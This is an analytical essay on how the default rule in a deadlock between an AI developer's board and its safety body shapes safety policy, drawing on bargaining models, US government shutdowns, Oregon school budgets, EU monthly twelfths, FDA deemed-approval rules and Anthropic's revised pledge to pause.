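As before, the board prefers 3 and the safety body prefers 7, and each wants a rule as close as possible to its own point. Suppose each knows what the other wants, one of them makes a single final offer, and a body accepts an offer it finds exactly as good as the default. Romer and Rosenthal make the same assumption about ties.

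An old policy at 5 is inside the gridlock range, so it stays at 5 whoever writes the offer.

Now suppose the old policy has drifted to 2. The safety body would accept any stricter rule, so the board offers its own favorite, 3, and gets it. If the safety body makes the offer instead, it can get a rule as strict as 4, the most the board will accept.

The engineer's model has no rules, so the default is about 0. The board would still offer 3. But if the safety body writes the offer, it could now get 6, because a board that wants some monitoring is as unhappy with no rule as with a rule at 6. Having no rule therefore gives the board a good bargaining position only if the board writes the offer.

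If the default is a full pause, at 10, the safety body will accept any rule down to 4, so the board offers 4 when it makes the offer. If the safety body makes the offer, it proposes 7. The board accepts because 7 is four units from its preferred point, while the pause is seven units away.

Under the stricter-of-two rule, the safety body already has its 7 and refuses every change.

| What applies if the bodies disagree | Result if the board writes the offer | Result if the safety body writes the offer |
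|---|---|---|
| The board has the final word | 3 | 3 |
| No rule for the model (0) | 3 | 6 |
| Old policy after drift (2) | 3 | 4 |
| Old policy (5) | 5 | 5 |
| Stricter of two drafts (7) | 7 | 7 |
| Full pause (10) | 4 | 7 |

When the board writes the offer, a pause leads to a rule of 4, which is much laxer than the 7 that the stricter-of-two rule leads to, and laxer even than keeping the old policy at 5. The safety body dislikes a pause too, so the board can get it to accept a laxer rule to avoid one, even though a pause looks like the most cautious default. At 4, the engineer might start her job at once under somewhat closer monitoring than the board first proposed, while at 7 she waits two months.

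A harsher pause makes this worse for the safety body. The board has to offer 6 when the default is 8, but only 5 when it is 9 and 4 when it is 10. A developer that threatens a total shutdown to strengthen its safety body may therefore weaken it.

Which body writes the offer changes the result by three units under a full pause but makes no difference under the stricter-of-two rule. A developer that lets its executives write the offer, as Anthropic does, and adds a pause should expect a result nearer 4 than 7. If the safety body wrote the offer during a pause instead, the result should be nearer 7.

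The result also depends heavily on how cautious the safety body is. If it prefers 9 instead of 7, it will refuse anything below 8, so the board must offer 8. A two-unit change in the safety body's preference therefore moves the result by four units. In general, if the safety body prefers *s* and the default is 10, the board has to offer 2*s* − 10, or its own preferred 3 if that is higher. If the safety body prefers 6.5 or below, the result is always 3. A pause default therefore rewards a developer for appointing very cautious people to its safety body, and gives moderate ones little influence.

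### When a body overstates what it wants

Under the stricter-of-two rule, a safety body does worse by asking for more than it wants, as negotiators often do, if the board knows its real preference. A safety body that prefers 7 might submit a draft at 10. The draft takes effect as the interim rule and puts the company in a full pause. The board can then offer 4, which is as close to 7 as 10 is. An honest draft would have kept the rule at 7. A draft at 8 would lead the board to offer 6, so each unit of exaggeration moves the offer one unit further below what the safety body wants.

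Exaggerating is a serious mistake for the safety body only if it cannot withdraw its draft. If it can, it rejects the offer of 4, submits a new draft at 7, and loses only some time. A developer might want to make drafts final to discourage exaggeration, but that would let the board manipulate the outcome. Since either body can tighten the rules alone, the board could submit a draft at 10, stopping all work on the model, and then offer the safety body 4. The safety body would have no better option, even though its own draft was honest.

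The trick fails if the board can withdraw its draft, because the board suffers most from the pause and the safety body can wait for the board to give up. Letting each body revise its own draft seems better on balance, since it protects the safety body's 7. But it also means a body loses little by exaggerating, so the safety body could still try an inflated draft to win a concession on something unrelated.

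Under a pause default, the safety body can gain by exaggerating. The default is 10 whatever the safety body asks for, so its statements affect only the board's guess about what it will accept. If a safety body that wants 7 persuades the board that it wants 8.5, the board offers exactly 7. But if the board believes the safety body wants 10, the board sees no point in making an offer and the pause continues. When the old policy is at 5 and stays in force, neither body can gain by exaggerating, because the other won't agree to move whatever it hears.

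### School budgets in Oregon

Researchers had an unusually good chance to test the model in Oregon's school districts. A district could collect a certain amount of tax each year without a vote, and anything more needed the voters' approval. Romer and Rosenthal describe the limit, in simplified form, as an amount tied to the district's spending in 1916, plus 6 percent for each year since. The limit was zero in many districts, and school officials in the 1970s could not change what their districts had spent in 1916.

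Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that held budget elections in 1971. They estimated that schools needed about $211 per student to stay open. Districts whose fallback was just below that level proposed budgets 14.3 percent higher than those of districts just above it, after allowing for family income, the local cost of taxes and the number of students per household. That fits the theory, since schools would close with a fallback of $200 per student, just as they would with no money at all.

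Education Week (1981) reported that the Estacada district did close its schools after voters rejected a tax increase by 149 votes. But such closures were rare, as the model predicts if voters usually gave in.

The same study found that voters behaved as if state aid to their schools did not exist. The average grant was about $229 per student, enough on its own to keep most schools open. Voters who overlooked it thought a "no" vote was more dangerous than it was, which benefited superintendents. A bargain between a board and a safety body likewise depends on what each body believes the default is. A board could gain by letting the safety body think a pause would also stop the research the safety body favors most.

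In 1987 Oregon voters changed the default by approving a "safety net" that let a district keep collecting the previous year's amount if they rejected its new budget. Before then the fallback was often zero or very low, and from 1987 through 1990 it was at least the previous year's spending in dollars. In *The twilight of the setter* (2017), Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal compared elections from the two periods and found that the safety net "sharply limited" the proposer's ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

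This is better evidence than a comparison of districts in a single year, because the rule changed for the whole state at once. It also supports the argument that keeping the old policy in force protects the side that cannot write the offer, provided that side finds the old policy tolerable.

Voters used their new freedom to refuse. By September 1987, 37 of the state's 304 districts were relying on the safety net, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform*, and critics were already calling it a "safety noose". Less than two years later, Mathis (1989), in *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week*, put the number at 48. The safety net kept last year's budget without adjusting it for rising costs, so it bought less each year. An old AI safety policy has much the same problem if it stays in force while models improve.

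Other studies mostly support the idea that a bad fallback helps the proposer, at least in large districts. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, studied Oregon elections from 1981 to 1986 and found that large districts used low fallbacks and implied threats of closure to get more money than voters wanted to spend. In a study of 544 districts in New York, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley likewise found that large districts behaved as if they were trying to maximize their budgets, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted.

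A board and a safety body are much more like a small district. They meet often, and the safety body can suggest a different rule instead of voting no. The board may therefore find it hard to make a final offer, which would raise the result under a pause above 4. But Oregon's superintendents could also try again after a defeat, and they gave up very little. Of the 42 districts that lost their first vote in 1971, 16 proposed the same budget again, three asked for slightly more, and only 10 cut their request by more than 2 percent.

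A developer can also change how much consent a proposer needs. Grosz and Milton (2025), in *Relaxing electoral constraints in local education funding*, studied a California reform that lowered the share of votes needed to approve borrowing for school buildings. They found that officials then proposed larger taxes, which got less support from voters, and that approved spending doubled. If a safety body lowered the vote needed to accept a draft from two-thirds of its members to a simple majority, the board would probably offer less.

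### When today's agreement is tomorrow's default

The disputes described so far each end with one decision. In practice, the bodies will meet again when the next model arrives, and whatever they agreed last time will be the default. Each body therefore has a reason to refuse a rule it likes, because that rule would stay in force if they deadlocked at the next meeting.

Suppose a break-in makes even the board want strict security this year, so it would gain one point from a strict rule. Next year, when conditions return to normal, the board would lose two points from the same rule and the safety body would gain two. If the board agrees to the rule now, the safety body will veto its repeal next year. The board would then lose more than it gained, so unless it cares little about next year, it refuses a safeguard that both bodies currently want.

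The safety body has the same problem in reverse. If a strict rule is in force during an unusually calm year, both bodies might prefer to relax it. But the safety body will refuse if it expects the board to block a return to the strict rule later.

Dziuda and Loeper (2011) prove in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* that this effect can be severe. In their basic model, two players repeatedly choose between two policies. Events change what each player wants between rounds, and sometimes both want the same policy. The current policy stays unless both vote to change it, and the chosen policy becomes the default in the next round.

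Each player votes for one policy unless the other is better by more than a certain margin. This bias depends on what she expects to want in rounds when the players disagree, rather than on what she usually wants, because the default decides the outcome only in those rounds. Even if both players prefer the lax policy on average, the more cautious one still leans toward the strict policy in every vote.

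The biases also reinforce themselves. If both players resist change, the current policy is likely to last longer, so having the right one in place matters more, and both resist harder. Dziuda and Loeper find that when the players care enough about the future, the policy can stop responding to events entirely. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2010, they show that even players with very similar preferences can behave as if they were far apart. A safety body may therefore reject a sensible compromise only because it is worried about where the next negotiation will start, and not because its views are extreme.

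Rules that make it easier to move policy in one direction can backfire for the same reason. In the US budget process, some measures that raise spending or cut revenue need 60 percent of the votes, while measures that reduce the deficit need only a simple majority. Dziuda and Loeper suggest that this could hinder deficit reduction, because lawmakers know that a cut will be hard to reverse. A stricter-of-two rule also makes tightening easier than loosening. The board has little to fear from submitting a strict draft during a scare if it can withdraw the draft afterward on its own, but it might prefer to submit nothing if withdrawal would require the safety body's consent.

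A final-word rule removes the problem because a body that can change the policy whenever it likes has no need to protect its position. In the 2010 version, Dziuda and Loeper show that the distortion is sometimes so bad that each player would rather let the other decide everything than keep a veto. This is a stronger argument for a single decider than speed or convenience, though it assumes that the two sides' preferences are not too far apart.

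### Expiry clauses

Another remedy is an expiry clause, which ends a policy on a set date unless the bodies renew it. In the break-in example, the board would accept the strict rule for a year if it knew the rule would then lapse, because it would gain its one point and lose nothing later.

Without an expiry date, temporary rules can last for decades. In 1978 Britain introduced the Barnett formula, which adjusts public spending in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, as a temporary measure, and it has been in use ever since (Buisseret and Bernhardt, *Dynamics of Policymaking*, 2017). British income tax, by contrast, lapses unless Parliament renews it every year.

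Dziuda and Loeper model an expiry clause as a default that returns to the same fixed policy in every round, whatever the players last agreed. In the 2010 version they show that this makes the players better off overall under fairly mild conditions. They qualify this in the 2011 version, where a fixed default does better when the events that affect both players are temporary and don't recur. When such events do recur, as recessions do, the default may need to change with them, just as many countries adjust pensions for inflation.

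The conditions matter a lot for AI because models keep getting more capable, whereas a security scare may pass. A clause that returned the company to last year's rules would often return it to rules that no longer fit. A developer could instead tie the fallback to a measurement, for example by automatically raising the share of a model's work that the monitoring team has to read as the model's score on a hacking test rises. Both bodies would have to trust the test, which is a problem if it becomes outdated as quickly as Anthropic's tests have.

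The policy that applies after the expiry date matters at least as much. Romer and Rosenthal wrote when Congress was considering a bill to make agencies justify federal programs from zero every five years. Supporters wanted to get rid of outdated programs, but Romer and Rosenthal warned that the bill could make agencies more powerful, because busy committees would approve large budgets for essential programs rather than let their funding fall to zero.

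An AI developer would face the same danger if its policy expired and left no rules. With the default at 0, a board that writes the offer gets a policy at 3, and a safety body that writes it gets one at 6. If a full pause took effect when the policy expired, the board would get 4 and the safety body 7. Either way, expiry gives whoever writes the renewal a large advantage. That advantage would disappear if a temporary rule expired and a standing rule at 5 took its place.

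This danger cannot arise in Dziuda and Loeper's model, because it has only two policies and making the offer gives no advantage. Together, the two papers offer reasonable support for short-lived additions to a moderate permanent policy, but only weak support for letting the whole policy lapse.

### Waiting for a better moment

Buisseret and Bernhardt extend Romer and Rosenthal's model to two rounds, and the people who propose or veto may change between them. They find that a proposer may ask for less than it could get, because a modest reform would make others content with the new default and less willing to accept further change. In 1969, for instance, left-wing Labour members of the British Parliament who wanted to abolish the House of Lords helped defeat a plan to reform it. Their leader, Michael Foot, feared that a partial reform would help the Lords survive.

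A body that can veto may reason the same way. Suppose there is no rule for a new model, the board offers 3, and the safety body expects to make the next offer in a year. If the safety body accepts, the rule will stay at 3, four units from what it wants. If it refuses, there will be no rule for a year, which is seven units away, but it can then get the board to accept 6, which is one unit away. Over three years, the distances add up to 12 if it accepts and 9 if it refuses. Refusing leaves a possibly dangerous model without rules for a year, although both bodies would have preferred some rule from the beginning.

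Repeated bargaining can also favor a single body with a veto. Nunnari (2018), in *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power*, analyzes three people who divide a sum of money in each round. A proposal needs the veto player and one other vote, and if it fails, the last division applies again. In the model, the veto player's share gradually approaches the whole sum, however patient the players are. In laboratory experiments, the veto player's share rose over time, and faster in groups with less reason to care about the future. The theory predicts that the veto player can't take everything if only the other two may make proposals.

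This result probably matters less when two approving bodies each have a veto. Nunnari notes earlier work showing that when every member has a veto, repeated bargaining gives the players the same payoffs as a single negotiation. Choosing a safety rule also differs from dividing money, because any strictness the board gives up does not go to the safety body. The warning applies more to a developer where one trust has a veto and several factions on the board compete for its support.

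### Better drafts, hidden facts and reputations

The strictness scale leaves out the quality of a proposal. In *Veto Players and Policy Entrepreneurship* (Hirsch and Shotts, 2015), a proposer can also work to improve a policy in ways everyone values, such as lower costs. Each player's payoff is the policy's quality minus the square of its distance from the player's preferred point. If the stricter-of-two rule holds the policy at 7, a board that wants to move it to 5 has to add four units of quality to win the safety body's consent. It might do that by building monitoring software that catches more dangerous behaviour and raises fewer false alarms.

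Under a full pause, the safety body will accept 4 with no improvement. A default that the safety body likes can therefore produce better safeguards, provided the board dislikes it enough and is skilled enough to develop them. Hirsch and Shotts find that a veto can instead cause gridlock if the board doesn't much mind the default or doesn't know how to improve on it.

The models also assume that each body knows how a rule will work out. But much of a real dispute is about how dangerous the AI model is, and new tests could move the safety body's position from 7 to 5 or to 9. If the default is a pause and the board writes the offer, a move from 7 to 9 raises the offer from 4 to 8, so the board has a strong interest in the test results and perhaps in who runs the tests.

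One body may also know more than the other about the default. Banks (1990), in *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information*, extends Romer and Rosenthal's model to a case where only the proposer knows for certain what will happen if the offer fails. The other side can then learn about the default from the offer. If the board suddenly offers generous concessions to end a pause, the safety body may conclude that the pause is hurting the company more than it had realized, and hold out for more. A careful board would anticipate this and might offer less than it was willing to concede.

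The safety body's reputation is another reason to doubt the figure of 4. A safety body that prefers 7 finds a rule at 4 and a full pause equally bad, so it loses nothing by refusing the board's offer of 4. If refusing persuades the board that it really prefers 9, it will get much better offers on this model and the next one. A board that wants a quick agreement would therefore have to offer noticeably more than 4, and how much more depends on how often the two bodies expect to negotiate again.

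## Whether a costly default is kept when it comes due

A painful default pushes two bodies toward agreement only if both expect it to take effect. Whoever would suffer most from it has a reason to change it beforehand. In a company, the board would usually suffer most, and it may also have the power to rewrite the policy.

If the board is certain that refusing an offer will lead to a full pause, it accepts a rule at 7 on the strictness scale when the safety body writes the offer. Now suppose both bodies see a one-in-two chance that the board would cancel the pause and impose its own rule at 3. If the board refuses, it gets either a pause, which is seven units from what it wants, or exactly what it wants. The average distance is 3.5 units, so the board won't accept anything stricter than 6.5. If the pause has only a one-in-four chance of holding, that limit falls to 4.75. The same doubt matters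 less when the board writes the offer, because it moves the result only from 4 to 3.25.

AI developers have seldom had a default like this, but governments have been missing budget deadlines for decades.

### Shutdowns in Washington

The money for US federal agencies runs out every year. The Antideficiency Act bars officials from spending more than Congress has granted (Louk and Gamage 2015, *Preventing Government Shutdowns*). Until 1980, agencies mostly kept working through funding gaps. Then Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti concluded that the act required them to stop, except for work such as protecting life and property. His reading turned a mild default into a costly one, though Congress had not changed the law.

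| Major lapses in funding since 1995 | Length |
|---|---|
| November 1995 | 5 days |
| December 1995 to January 1996 | 21 days |
| October 2013 | 16 days |
| December 2018 to January 2019 (part of the government) | 35 days |
| October to November 2025 | 43 days |
| February to April 2026 (Department of Homeland Security) | 76 days |

The threat of a shutdown has not been enough to produce budgets on time, and the last three major lapses each set a record. Louk and Gamage compare such talks to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Rigid parties make take-it-or-leave-it demands and threaten each other with a shutdown. A costly default helps only if at least one side is willing to back down.

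The 76-day lapse lasted as long as it did partly because politicians had softened its effects. Democrats refused to fund Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Border Patrol without reforms such as a ban on agents' face masks. But a law passed in 2025 had already given both agencies tens of billions of dollars, so they kept operating almost as normal. According to CBS News' *Trump signs bill funding DHS, ending record-breaking 76-day shutdown*, the Coast Guard, the airport screeners and the disaster-relief agency were hit hardest instead. In March the president ordered the Department of Homeland Security to pay its staff with money meant for other purposes. The department expected that money to run out by the beginning of May, and Congress passed a funding bill on April 30.

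That bill left out the two disputed agencies. Republicans planned to fund them for three years through a procedure that needs no Democratic votes. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs DHS funding bill in end to monthslong political battle* called this the only way to avoid major concessions. The two parties never agreed on the reforms. A pause at an AI developer could fail in the same way if the board's favorite project were exempt and the safety team's experiments were not.

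Shutdowns also tend to end in postponement. According to Fox News' *Government shutdown ends as Trump signs bill, but DHS funding deadline looms*, the law that ended the 2025 lapse kept spending at existing levels until January 30. A short partial shutdown followed. The next stopgap expires on December 11, 2026. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on November 30 that another lapse would be the third of the year, and that a senator on the appropriations committee expected one more temporary extension, into February or March. CRFB, a group that campaigns for fiscal restraint, reports in its *Better Budget Process Initiative* that the federal government has run on such extensions for an average of five months a year since 1997.

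Two approving bodies could avoid a pause in the same way, by extending the old policy a month at a time. The company would then keep operating under that policy even though the framework's written default is a pause.

### Automatic cuts that nobody was supposed to want

In 2011 Congress designed a default unattractive enough to force a deal. The Budget Control Act gave a committee of six Republicans and six Democrats until late November to agree on a plan to reduce the deficit. If Congress did not then pass at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years, automatic cuts would begin in January 2013. Half would come from defense, which Republicans especially wanted to protect, and half from other programs.

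The committee gave up two days before its deadline. Congress then postponed the cuts by two months and reduced the first year's total by $24 billion. The remaining cuts of about $85 billion took effect on March 1, 2013. They reduced funding by nearly 8 percent for most defense programs and by 5 percent for most domestic programs that Congress funds each year.

Congress let the default take effect, although the threat of it had failed to produce the intended agreement. One reason may be that Congress had already made the default bearable. The act exempted Social Security and Medicaid and capped the cut in Medicare payments at 2 percent, so many voters would have noticed little at first.

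They did notice late flights in April, when the aviation agency began sending air traffic controllers home without pay. Within a week, Congress had passed a bill letting the agency move money from elsewhere to stop this. Programs whose cuts did not delay flights waited longer for relief. In December 2013 Congress raised the spending limits for the next two years by a total of $63 billion, and it agreed to further increases in 2015, 2018 and 2019. The 2018 and 2019 increases were much larger, at roughly $300 billion for each two-year period.

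Each increase needed votes from both parties and got them because the cuts hurt both. The cuts were balanced to make the default a fair threat, but this also gave the parties a shared interest in removing it. A pause that an AI developer's board and safety body both dislike has the same weakness. It is less serious than it sounds, though, because the safety body in the example would lift the pause only for a rule at 4 or above.

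### Europe's monthly twelfths

The European Union has a much gentler default. Under Article 315 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, if the year begins without a budget, the EU can spend up to one twelfth of last year's amount under each heading each month, or one twelfth of the amount in the new draft, whichever is lower.

The European Parliament rejected the 1980 budget in December 1979, and the institutions ran on monthly twelfths of the previous year's budget until July. They did so again for about the first five months of 1985. Nobody had to close an office or invent an emergency exemption, and the treaty provides a regular way to approve extra spending when a month's twelfth is too little. The institutions kept to the default, but it was comfortable enough for the dispute to last half a year.

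The European rule hurts new programs most, because they have no amount from last year to divide by twelve and so get no money. Most safety frameworks, by contrast, leave a new kind of model unrestricted.

### Do states that risk a shutdown finish sooner?

The American states offer a better test, because some shut down without a budget and others keep spending. Klarner, Phillips and Muckler (2012) examined when every state adopted its budget over 46 years. The timing supported their argument that politicians have more reason to compromise, even if it means giving up some of their own policy goals, when failing to pass a budget would do them serious political and personal harm.

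*Is Divided Government a Cause of Legislative Delay?* (Kirkland and Phillips, 2018) compared years in which a small shift in votes would have changed whether one party controlled both the legislature and the governor's office. About 19 percent of state budgets between 1968 and 2010 were late. Divided control made lateness more likely overall, but it made no difference in states with shutdown rules, according to Kirkland's *Are Divided Governments the Cause of Delays and Shutdowns?* (Niskanen Center, 2019). That is encouraging for supporters of a pause default, because a board and a safety body with separate loyalties resemble a divided government. Comparing close elections gives fairly convincing evidence that divided control causes delay, but it can't show that shutdown rules kept budgets on time, because states did not adopt those rules at random.

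The economist David Dreyer Lassen studied state budgets from 1988 to 2007 and found that states with milder consequences for missing the deadline had more late budgets and longer delays. But in "Lessons from state governments about the government shutdown", he thought it more likely that the lateness came before the milder consequences, because states that keep missing the deadline eventually pass laws to make missing it less painful. Such laws aren't needed in states that are always on time, and one budget director said his state had never had a late budget and never would.

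CRFB's 2018 figures, by contrast, show that budgets were late slightly more often in states that risked a shutdown (eight of 30, or 27 percent) than in states with automatic extensions (five of 20, or 25 percent). Thirteen late budgets in one year are too few to outweigh studies covering decades, and the comparison doesn't account for which states had divided governments. The figures are still a reason not to expect too much from a harsh default.

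A late budget no longer shuts down Pennsylvania's government, as it did for a day in July 2007. In 2009 the state's highest court ruled that the state must pay its workers even without a budget, and since then it has had impasses of 270 days and, in 2025, 135 days. In Pennsylvania Capital-Star's *Why elections mean faster state budgets in Pennsylvania* (2026), a Republican strategist described the new attitude as "Yeah, whatever. You guys fight it out." The ruling can't be the whole explanation, because late budgets had already become common under the governor who took office in 2003.

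The ruling mostly shifted the cost of an impasse onto schools, counties and community organizations. PublicSource reports that schools and counties have no guarantee of payment and sometimes have to borrow. In a survey of nearly 200 community organizations after the 2025 impasse, most had used up their reserves, and close to half had cut staff, hours or services. The legislators who could have ended the impasse did not bear those costs. Similarly, if a developer's pause mainly hurts customers or junior researchers, its directors may be able to tolerate it for a long time.

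Legislators act faster when delay hurts them personally. Over two decades, Pennsylvania's budget talks lasted about three times as long in years without state elections as in election years. In 2026, with most seats up for election, the budget was less than two weeks late, partly because lawmakers avoided the hard subjects. They postponed regulating gambling machines, despite a court deadline in October, and balanced the budget on paper by deferring medical bills. Two bodies that agreed on a safety framework to escape a pause might likewise leave out the threshold they were arguing about.

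### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first safety policy, published in September 2023, tied its numbered levels of safeguards to what models could do. If a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause its development and deployment. The pledge was meant to be costly, which gave staff who might otherwise have prioritized other work a reason to build the safeguards in time.

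Anthropic could get out of the pledge by invoking an exception or by amending the policy. The first version of the policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened this exception considerably. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. GovAI concluded that all the commitments had therefore been conditional in principle.

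The pledge worked for a while. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its third level of safeguards, including filters to stop people from using its models to make biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the policy, believes the company would not have made those filters so hard to evade without something like the policy. But in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he attributes most of the effect to a public goal that the company's leaders supported, rather than to fear of a pause.

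The next levels were much harder to meet. Readers generally took them to require protection against government-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without stopping development, possibly for years, or slowing it so much that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

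The threat of a pause also began to affect the judgments that would trigger it. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could badly damage the company, so Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. The evidence was often unclear enough that people could honestly doubt whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

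Version 3.0 replaced the pledge on February 24, 2026, before the pledge had come due. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals, such as maintaining its existing safeguards, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its strictest security standards moved to the second category. In place of a pause, the company publishes risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and it grades its own progress toward them. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to be a strong enough incentive. The company can bear these consequences, but they do not keep a model switched off.

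This was a policy change for the board to approve, not a deadlock, and nobody has reported that the Long-Term Benefit Trust objected. Semafor quoted a board member publicly defending the decision to give up "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The episode is evidence of the more basic problem that a company can cancel its own threat, but it doesn't show whether a pause would survive a dispute between two bodies that both had to consent to its removal.

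### The delays that remain

Anthropic mainly argued that if it stopped, careless rivals would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Karnofsky did not believe that a policy like this would make any leading AI company slow down significantly on its own, and he thought some competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity.

OpenAI's partial pause over Astra six months later is some evidence against his view, but it lasted weeks and the company ended it on its own judgment. It doesn't show that a company would keep a pledge that could stop development for years.

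An appendix to Anthropic's new policy retains two promises to delay, both of which depend on competitors. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, which the company now defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
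| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, the situation that originally worried Anthropic. Both also require evidence about other companies' private work, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to be sure which situation applies. By July, version 3.4 had added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which leaves the decision entirely to the company.

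GovAI describes the change as a reversal of Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts with less demanding safeguards and raises them if rivals do the same or if it is clearly ahead. When the evidence about rivals is unclear, the laxer rule therefore stays in place, rather than the stricter one as before.

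Critics thought the original pledge had never been a commitment. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. He recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the policy. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples. A defender of the policy answered that its text clearly stated when Anthropic would pause, and that the company's power to revise the text was a separate matter.

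For a default, the main issue is the power to revise the text. The emergency exception in the second version applied only if a rival was close to a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and Anthropic promised to invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. An amendment needed only consultation, the board's approval and a published text. Anthropic wrote that the dangerous race it feared had "not yet arisen", so in February only an amendment was clearly available as a way to avoid the default.

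Karnofsky responds that a last-minute change would have been worse, because rivals would have learned that a company can drop such promises as soon as keeping them hurts the company. That is a fair reason to act early, but acting early also meant that the public never saw whether the threat of a pause would have improved security.

### What makes a default hold

A default is most secure when the people it hurts cannot change it alone. The Homeland Security lapse lasted 76 days because neither party could reopen the whole department without the other, and Congress needed votes from both to ease the automatic cuts. Anthropic's board, by contrast, could change its pledge without anyone else's consent. A developer that wants its pause to be credible should therefore require both bodies to approve any change to the pause clause, including its exceptions and the definitions it relies on. This requirement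 would not have saved Anthropic's pledge if the Trust had found the argument about rivals convincing.

A default is also more likely to be kept if outsiders can see a breach. A closed government office is hard to hide, and so is a new version of a published policy, so critics could respond to Anthropic's change the day it appeared. Work on an unreleased model is nearly invisible. If the board quietly let the engineer start her job during a pause, the safety body might not find out for weeks, and the public might never know. The company could give the safety body direct access to records of who is running which models, and announce publicly when a pause begins and ends.

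Legal backing makes it riskier to evade a default quietly, but its effect depends on what the law protects. American officials stop work in a shutdown because a statute forbids spending without an appropriation. California's law on AI frameworks would help enforce a pause if an executive ignored it, but not if the board had properly repealed it. Courts can also weaken a default, as a Pennsylvania court did when it protected state workers' pay.

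The hardest condition to satisfy is that the default should be harsh enough to make people hurry but mild enough that they will keep it. The EU can run indefinitely on monthly twelfths of the previous year's budget, so it keeps to that rule but has little reason to hurry. If Congress fails to agree on the US borrowing limit, by contrast, the government could be unable to pay its debts. Kirkland observed that Congress always reached an agreement at the last minute because everybody expected the consequences to be terrible. That threat is believable because no single party can cancel it, whereas a company's board might well cancel a pause of several years. A pause on one model or one stage of work would probably be easier to keep than a halt to all development.

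Louk and Gamage doubt that governments need a painful default. They would rather have a temporary budget take over automatically, and think there are better ways to encourage compromise than threatening a shutdown. Their case is strong for governments, because most public services are worth continuing while politicians argue, but weaker for a new AI model, where continuing may be the dangerous option. A pause can be worthwhile because it prevents harm, even if it never speeds up an agreement.

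Budget disputes also differ from safety disputes in ways that make a company's pause seem less likely to last. Politicians know in advance when a fiscal year ends, while a developer may learn only from late test results that a model needs new rules. Voters can punish legislators for a shutdown, but a company's customers may be angrier about a pause than about its cancellation. A state that passes its budget late also doesn't lose its place to a neighboring state that finished on time. An AI developer that pauses might lose its place to a competitor, or its directors might believe it would, and that belief was enough to end Anthropic's pledge.

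## When a deadlock begins, what it covers and how it ends

Even if both bodies intend to keep a default, they need to define when it starts. Suppose the board sends the safety body its draft for the engineer's model, and three weeks later the safety body hasn't voted. Its members may be studying the draft, waiting for test results or hoping that the board gives up. The safety body hasn't rejected the draft, so a pause that takes effect "if the bodies disagree" may not have started.

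Some details can matter more than the choice of default: which event starts the default, which models and activities it covers, how long it lasts and who can end it. A pause that covers only internal use of one model and ends after two months makes the engineer wait exactly as long as the stricter-of-two rule does. Keeping an old policy that bars staff from using an untested model without both bodies' consent works like a pause. People who argue for different defaults may want nearly the same thing once they specify these details.

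The event that starts the default is awkward to choose. If the default begins when one body votes down the other's draft, a body can delay it by never voting. If either body can declare a deadlock at any time, it can skip the negotiation. A developer can avoid both problems by counting days from the delivery of a draft, but it must then decide what to assume if nobody answers in time.

### Two meanings of silence

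If an approving body does not respond within a set time, the request is approved under a deemed approval rule and refused under a deemed refusal rule. American drug law applies both rules to the same drug at different times.

A company that wants to try a new drug on people must first file an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, which stops the trial. But under the U.S. Code's *New drugs*, nobody may put a new drug on the interstate market unless an FDA approval is in effect, however long the agency takes to decide.

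The difference makes sense because a trial exposes fewer people to a drug than selling it does, and doctors monitor the participants. The rule changes for more troubling trials, such as those that test a drug on people without their informed consent. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the FDA's written authorization before such a trial begins, although the agency has to answer within 30 days.

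Until 1962, silence counted as approval for sales too, so a company could sell a new drug 60 days after filing if the FDA did not object. In 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad often prescribed for morning sickness and that turned out to cause severe birth defects. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* recounts that the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, neither approved nor rejected the application. She found the animal and human studies incomplete, which gave her another 60 days. In WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024), the historian John Swann explains that the clock restarted several times because Kelsey kept asking for evidence.

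Her persistence kept a dangerous drug off the American market, but that protection depended on one official objecting before every deadline. A less scrupulous reviewer could have used the same power to delay a harmless drug indefinitely.

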